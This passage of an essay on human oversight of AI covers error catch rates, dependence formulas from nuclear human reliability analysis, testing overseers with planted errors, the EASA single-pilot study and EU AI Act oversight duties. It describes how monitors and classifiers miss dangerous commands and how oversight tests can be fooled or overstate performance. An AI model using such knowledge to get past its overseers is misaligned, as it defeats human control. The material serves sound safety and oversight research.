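The *covariance*, Cov(b, t), is positive when the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the same tasks where the first AI tends to introduce them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The first AI introduces a flaw in 2% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones, and the reviewer misses 5% of flaws in easy tasks and 35% in hard ones. The averages are 10% and 20%, and multiplying them gives an estimate that 2% of tasks will end with an undetected flaw. The true figure is 3.2%, because most of the flaws are in the hard tasks, where the reviewer misses more of them.

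Ghanem cites evidence that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable, and two 2026 studies in which coding agents often failed on the same inputs. Ghanem acknowledges it is still a hypothesis that AIs that write, defend and test the same software also fail together. Tools that work differently, such as programs that test code against fixed rules, can catch the kinds of flaw they cover even when the AIs all miss them.

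A project that wants an independent AI reviewer would need to know which model wrote the code. The Linux kernel's guidelines suggest that contributors name their tools. But in *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed a standard disclosure tag that records only the use of a language model, arguing that naming the model advertises proprietary products and adds little useful information.

The AI reviewer may also change how carefully people read code. One developer in Dhanorkar's interviews felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, which is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. The experiments on shared checking give reason to expect that developers catch fewer defects when they know an AI has already approved the code, but nobody appears to have measured this.

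A tired person may add little to a good automatic check. If the classifier lets through 11% of dangerous commands and a person catches 13.6% of those, 9.5% of all dangerous commands still get past both. This assumes the person is as good at spotting the commands the classifier missed as at spotting other dangerous commands. The person might prevent more harm by reviewing plans or the riskiest changes instead.

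In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team plans. Users who keep that setting approve fewer commands themselves, and they may well be safer than when they clicked "approve" on nearly everything. The consumer terms still hold them responsible for all the agent's actions, including those the classifier checks for them.

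## What a safety case can claim for a human check

Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for everything the company's coding agent does, but the terms don't show what share of the agent's mistakes users catch. A safety case needs that figure because it treats the overseer's check as a *barrier* that stops a certain share of errors.

If an AI makes an error in one case out of 1,000 and overseers catch 90% of these errors, the rate of harmful errors is

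0.001 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. If overseers really catch only 40%, it is 6 in 10,000.

If the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the harm doubles, because overseers miss 20% of errors instead of 10%. A falling catch rate can also outweigh an improvement in the AI. If a new version makes half as many errors, but overseers trust it so much that they catch 40% of them instead of 90%, harmful errors rise from 1 to 3 in 10,000. A safety case based on the old 90% rate would show a fall to 1 in 20,000.

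### When the person misses what the AI missed

A hospital may know only how often its radiologists miss tumours when they work alone. Even if that figure is 10%, they may miss far more than 10% of the tumours that the software missed. Those tumours may be unusually hard to see, and a radiologist may look less carefully at a scan the software has left unmarked. Specialists who estimate how often operators make mistakes, for example in nuclear power plants, call this *dependence*, meaning that a failure at one step makes a failure at the next more likely.

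The standard formulas come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which appeared as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. In these formulas, N is the chance of failing at the second step if the first step does not affect it. The table uses N = 0.1 and an AI that makes one error per 1,000 cases.

| Dependence | Formula for the miss rate | Miss rate | Harmful errors per 10,000 cases |
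|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

High dependence, for example, is equivalent to half of the failures at the first step making failure at the second step certain and the rest having no effect on it. That share falls to one in seven for moderate dependence and one in 20 for low dependence.

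If dependence is high, being more careful in general barely helps. A radiologist who halved N from 0.1 to 0.05 would reduce the miss rate only from 55% to 52.5%. Greater liability would help more if it made the radiologist less dependent on the software, for instance by giving them a reason to read each scan before seeing the software's result.

Swain and Guttmann developed these formulas for people carrying out tasks in nuclear plants, so applying them to an AI and its overseer is only an analogy. The closest equivalent in a nuclear plant is probably a person checking a colleague's work. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, a guide to a later method, has a section on this kind of checking.

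The numbers in the formulas are rough even for nuclear plants. According to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), the numbers have no documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Yang and Park estimated the linked share from the mistakes students made while starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, but each relied on only one or two students who had failed at both actions. A safety case can use the formulas to show how much the result depends on independence, but not to establish the actual catch rate.

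### What naming a responsible person proves

A safety case might state that a qualified radiologist reviews every scan and takes responsibility for the report. This is evidence about who has the duty to check and who may have to pay. To conclude that radiologists catch 90% of the software's misses, a reader would also have to assume that:

1. The radiologist expects a miss to cost them something, even if an insurer or employer pays the damages.
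2. That cost is high enough to make another minute of checking worthwhile when errors are rare.
3. The radiologist has a minute to spare.
4. The radiologist can recognise the error.
5. The radiologist responds by looking harder, and not by ordering more tests or deferring to the AI.

Each of these assumptions can fail. For example, American doctors' insurers usually pay the damages, and a programmer with 60 changes to review in a day has no time to spare. A hospital can therefore be clear about who is responsible and still catch only 40% of errors.

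A fact supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose half of all hospitals have a catch rate of 90% and the other half 40%, and that 95% of the first group and 90% of the second name a responsible radiologist. Learning that a hospital has named one then raises the chance that it belongs to the first group only from 50% to about 51%.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. Making an overseer liable mainly affects motivation. The deployer has much of the control over the other three conditions, so making the deployer liable might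 do more to improve them.

The division of liability still belongs in the safety case, but as an assumption to test. A hospital could claim that its radiologists caught 90% of errors in a test and that their liability hasn't changed since, instead of claiming that they catch 90% because they are responsible.

| Claim | Evidence | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes at most one error in 1,000 cases | Tests on cases with known answers | The AI or the mix of cases changes |
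| Overseers catch at least 90% of those errors | Known errors hidden in their normal work | The AI, staff, software or workload changes |
| Overseers' liability is the same as during the test | Contracts, insurance policies and disciplinary rules | Any of these changes |

A new contract with the software's maker would then be a reason to repeat the test.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

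Many airports test their baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. The software records whether the screener reports each one and gives feedback. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to suggestions for radar monitoring and industrial inspection that Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

These tests can reveal lapses of attention that a log of button presses would not show. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to find fewer planted items after ten minutes. The share they found dropped by 2% at first and then fell faster. EU rules limit each session of X-ray screening to 20 minutes, but according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know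 little about how performance changes during that time.

An AI's deployer could plant wrong answers in the same way. If overseers miss each planted error with probability m, the chance that they catch all n is (1 − m)ⁿ, which is 5% when m is about 3/n. So if overseers catch all of 30 planted errors, the deployer can be 95% confident that the overseers' miss rate is below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the overseers would have to catch all of 300 planted errors.

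Overseers who catch exactly 90% of errors would catch 30 out of 30 planted errors only about 4% of the time. A deployer would therefore usually do better to plant more errors and allow some misses. For example, 20 misses out of 300 would still be good evidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

The deployer could instead audit the cases that overseers have approved, but this takes much more work. By the same rule, showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 contain a harmful error would mean rechecking about 30,000 cases and finding nothing wrong. Testing the AI and its overseers separately could take as few as 3,000 cases for the AI and 30 planted errors for the overseers, if neither made a mistake. But multiplying the two results is valid only if overseers catch the AI's real errors as reliably as they catch planted ones.

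Planted errors would also make it much easier to test how liability affects checking. An employer could promise to cover any losses for a randomly chosen half of its teams, then compare the share of planted errors each half caught. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290,000 checks per group using only the AI's own errors. Planting errors in 1% of cases would reduce that to about 29,000. The customs office with a million declarations a year could then finish the test in about three weeks instead of seven months.

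Measuring attention also makes it possible to hold people to a standard, which is otherwise difficult because care is hard to observe. If an employer requires overseers to catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors, an overseer who normally catches 90% would fail about 4% of the time, and one who normally catches 60% would pass about 5% of the time.

A court would still not know whether the overseer paid attention to the case that led to the lawsuit, since even people with excellent scores have lapses. It could more easily judge whether the deployer measured the catch rate and what the deployer did when the rate fell. This fits Htin's proposal to define reasonable care as a set of processes that courts can verify.

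### How planted errors can mislead

Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the threat images planted in airport X-ray screening look artificial. Suppose overseers recognise half of the planted errors as fakes and report all of those, but catch only 60% of the rest. Their measured catch rate would be 80%, even though they catch only 60% of real errors. Overseers may also learn to recognise planted errors if the deployer keeps reusing them.

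Reusing the AI's own past mistakes makes the test more realistic, but the deployer can reuse only mistakes that somebody found. If everyone missed a certain kind of error, that kind will never appear in the test, so the test will probably overstate how often people catch the errors that are hardest to notice.

Planting errors also makes errors easier to catch, because people are better at noticing things that are less rare. If the AI gets 0.1% of cases wrong and the deployer plants errors in another 1%, overseers encounter errors 11 times as often. A deployer that measures a 90% catch rate and then stops planting errors can't assume that the rate will stay at 90%. The safety case should treat the planted errors as part of the barrier and require the deployer to keep using them.

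A catch rate may not be the right measure for some AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a researcher. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and harm could build up from many small actions that each look fine. Baum and colleagues propose that the researcher set rules in advance, including when the agent must ask for help, then later inspect the agent's records and revise the rules. A safety case for such an agent would need evidence that it follows the rules and asks for help when it should. The deployer could test this with planted tasks in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to finish.

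### One pilot at the controls

Aviation offers a precedent for demanding evidence about a human check. Aircraft manufacturers proposed removing one by letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as keeping both pilots on duty. The captain has final responsibility either way, so knowing who was responsible couldn't show whether the two arrangements were equally safe.

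In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) considered what would change in more than 20 situations, such as fuel leaks and medical emergencies, if only one pilot were in the cockpit. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments.

One of the second pilot's jobs is to notice if the first becomes incapacitated. In an older simulation, crew members took an average of about 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation, so Rutten and colleagues concluded that any replacement should perform about as well. They found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Cabin crew, which some cargo flights don't carry, could look in every 15 minutes, but they would take an average of seven and a half minutes to discover a sudden collapse and might not notice subtler problems.

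The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned to the cockpit. A pilot who has just woken up may not be much help at first, because grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes.

Some results were more encouraging. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted period of single-pilot flying as in normal operations, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. But the manufacturers hadn't provided details of some of the systems that would support a pilot flying alone, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well those systems would work.

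Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA reached the same conclusion for current cockpit designs. The agency wasn't willing to assume that flying with one pilot at the controls was safe, although neither conclusion proves that it is more dangerous. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead.

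EASA plans to introduce new cockpit technology while two pilots are still on duty, and any later reduction in crew would depend on that experience. A hospital that wants to replace one of two radiologists with an AI could likewise keep both at first and measure how many errors one radiologist working with the AI would have caught without the other.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers and support them.

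For certain biometric identification systems, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and they judge independently, 1% get past both. Under the nuclear formulas, which fit better here because both checkers are people, high dependence raises that to 5.5%. It therefore matters that the two people actually work separately.

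These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing many of the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the start dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply.

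Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that deployers should share makers' duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, because deployers control many of its causes, including workload and working conditions. The Act explicitly gives this duty only to makers, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it can plausibly be read to include deployers. They also caution that makers may do no more than tell overseers that the bias exists. A warning can help, as Kupfer and colleagues found when they told people that an AI could make errors, but overseers still need enough time to check.

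The duty would also be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves that an overseer was biased, and people may disagree about questions such as whether a hiring decision was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to consider it too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a similar choice between checklists and experiments. An auditor can easily confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseer has been trained, but neither fact shows that the overseer catches errors. An experiment can show this, but it needs expert staff, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement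 could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards.

They suggest combining the two approaches, which a deployer could do by planting errors. The checklist could record how many errors the deployer planted in the past three months, how many its overseers caught, and whether anyone's workload or liability had changed since. This would work best where the right answer is clear, as with a customs declaration, and less well where people disagree about what counts as an error.
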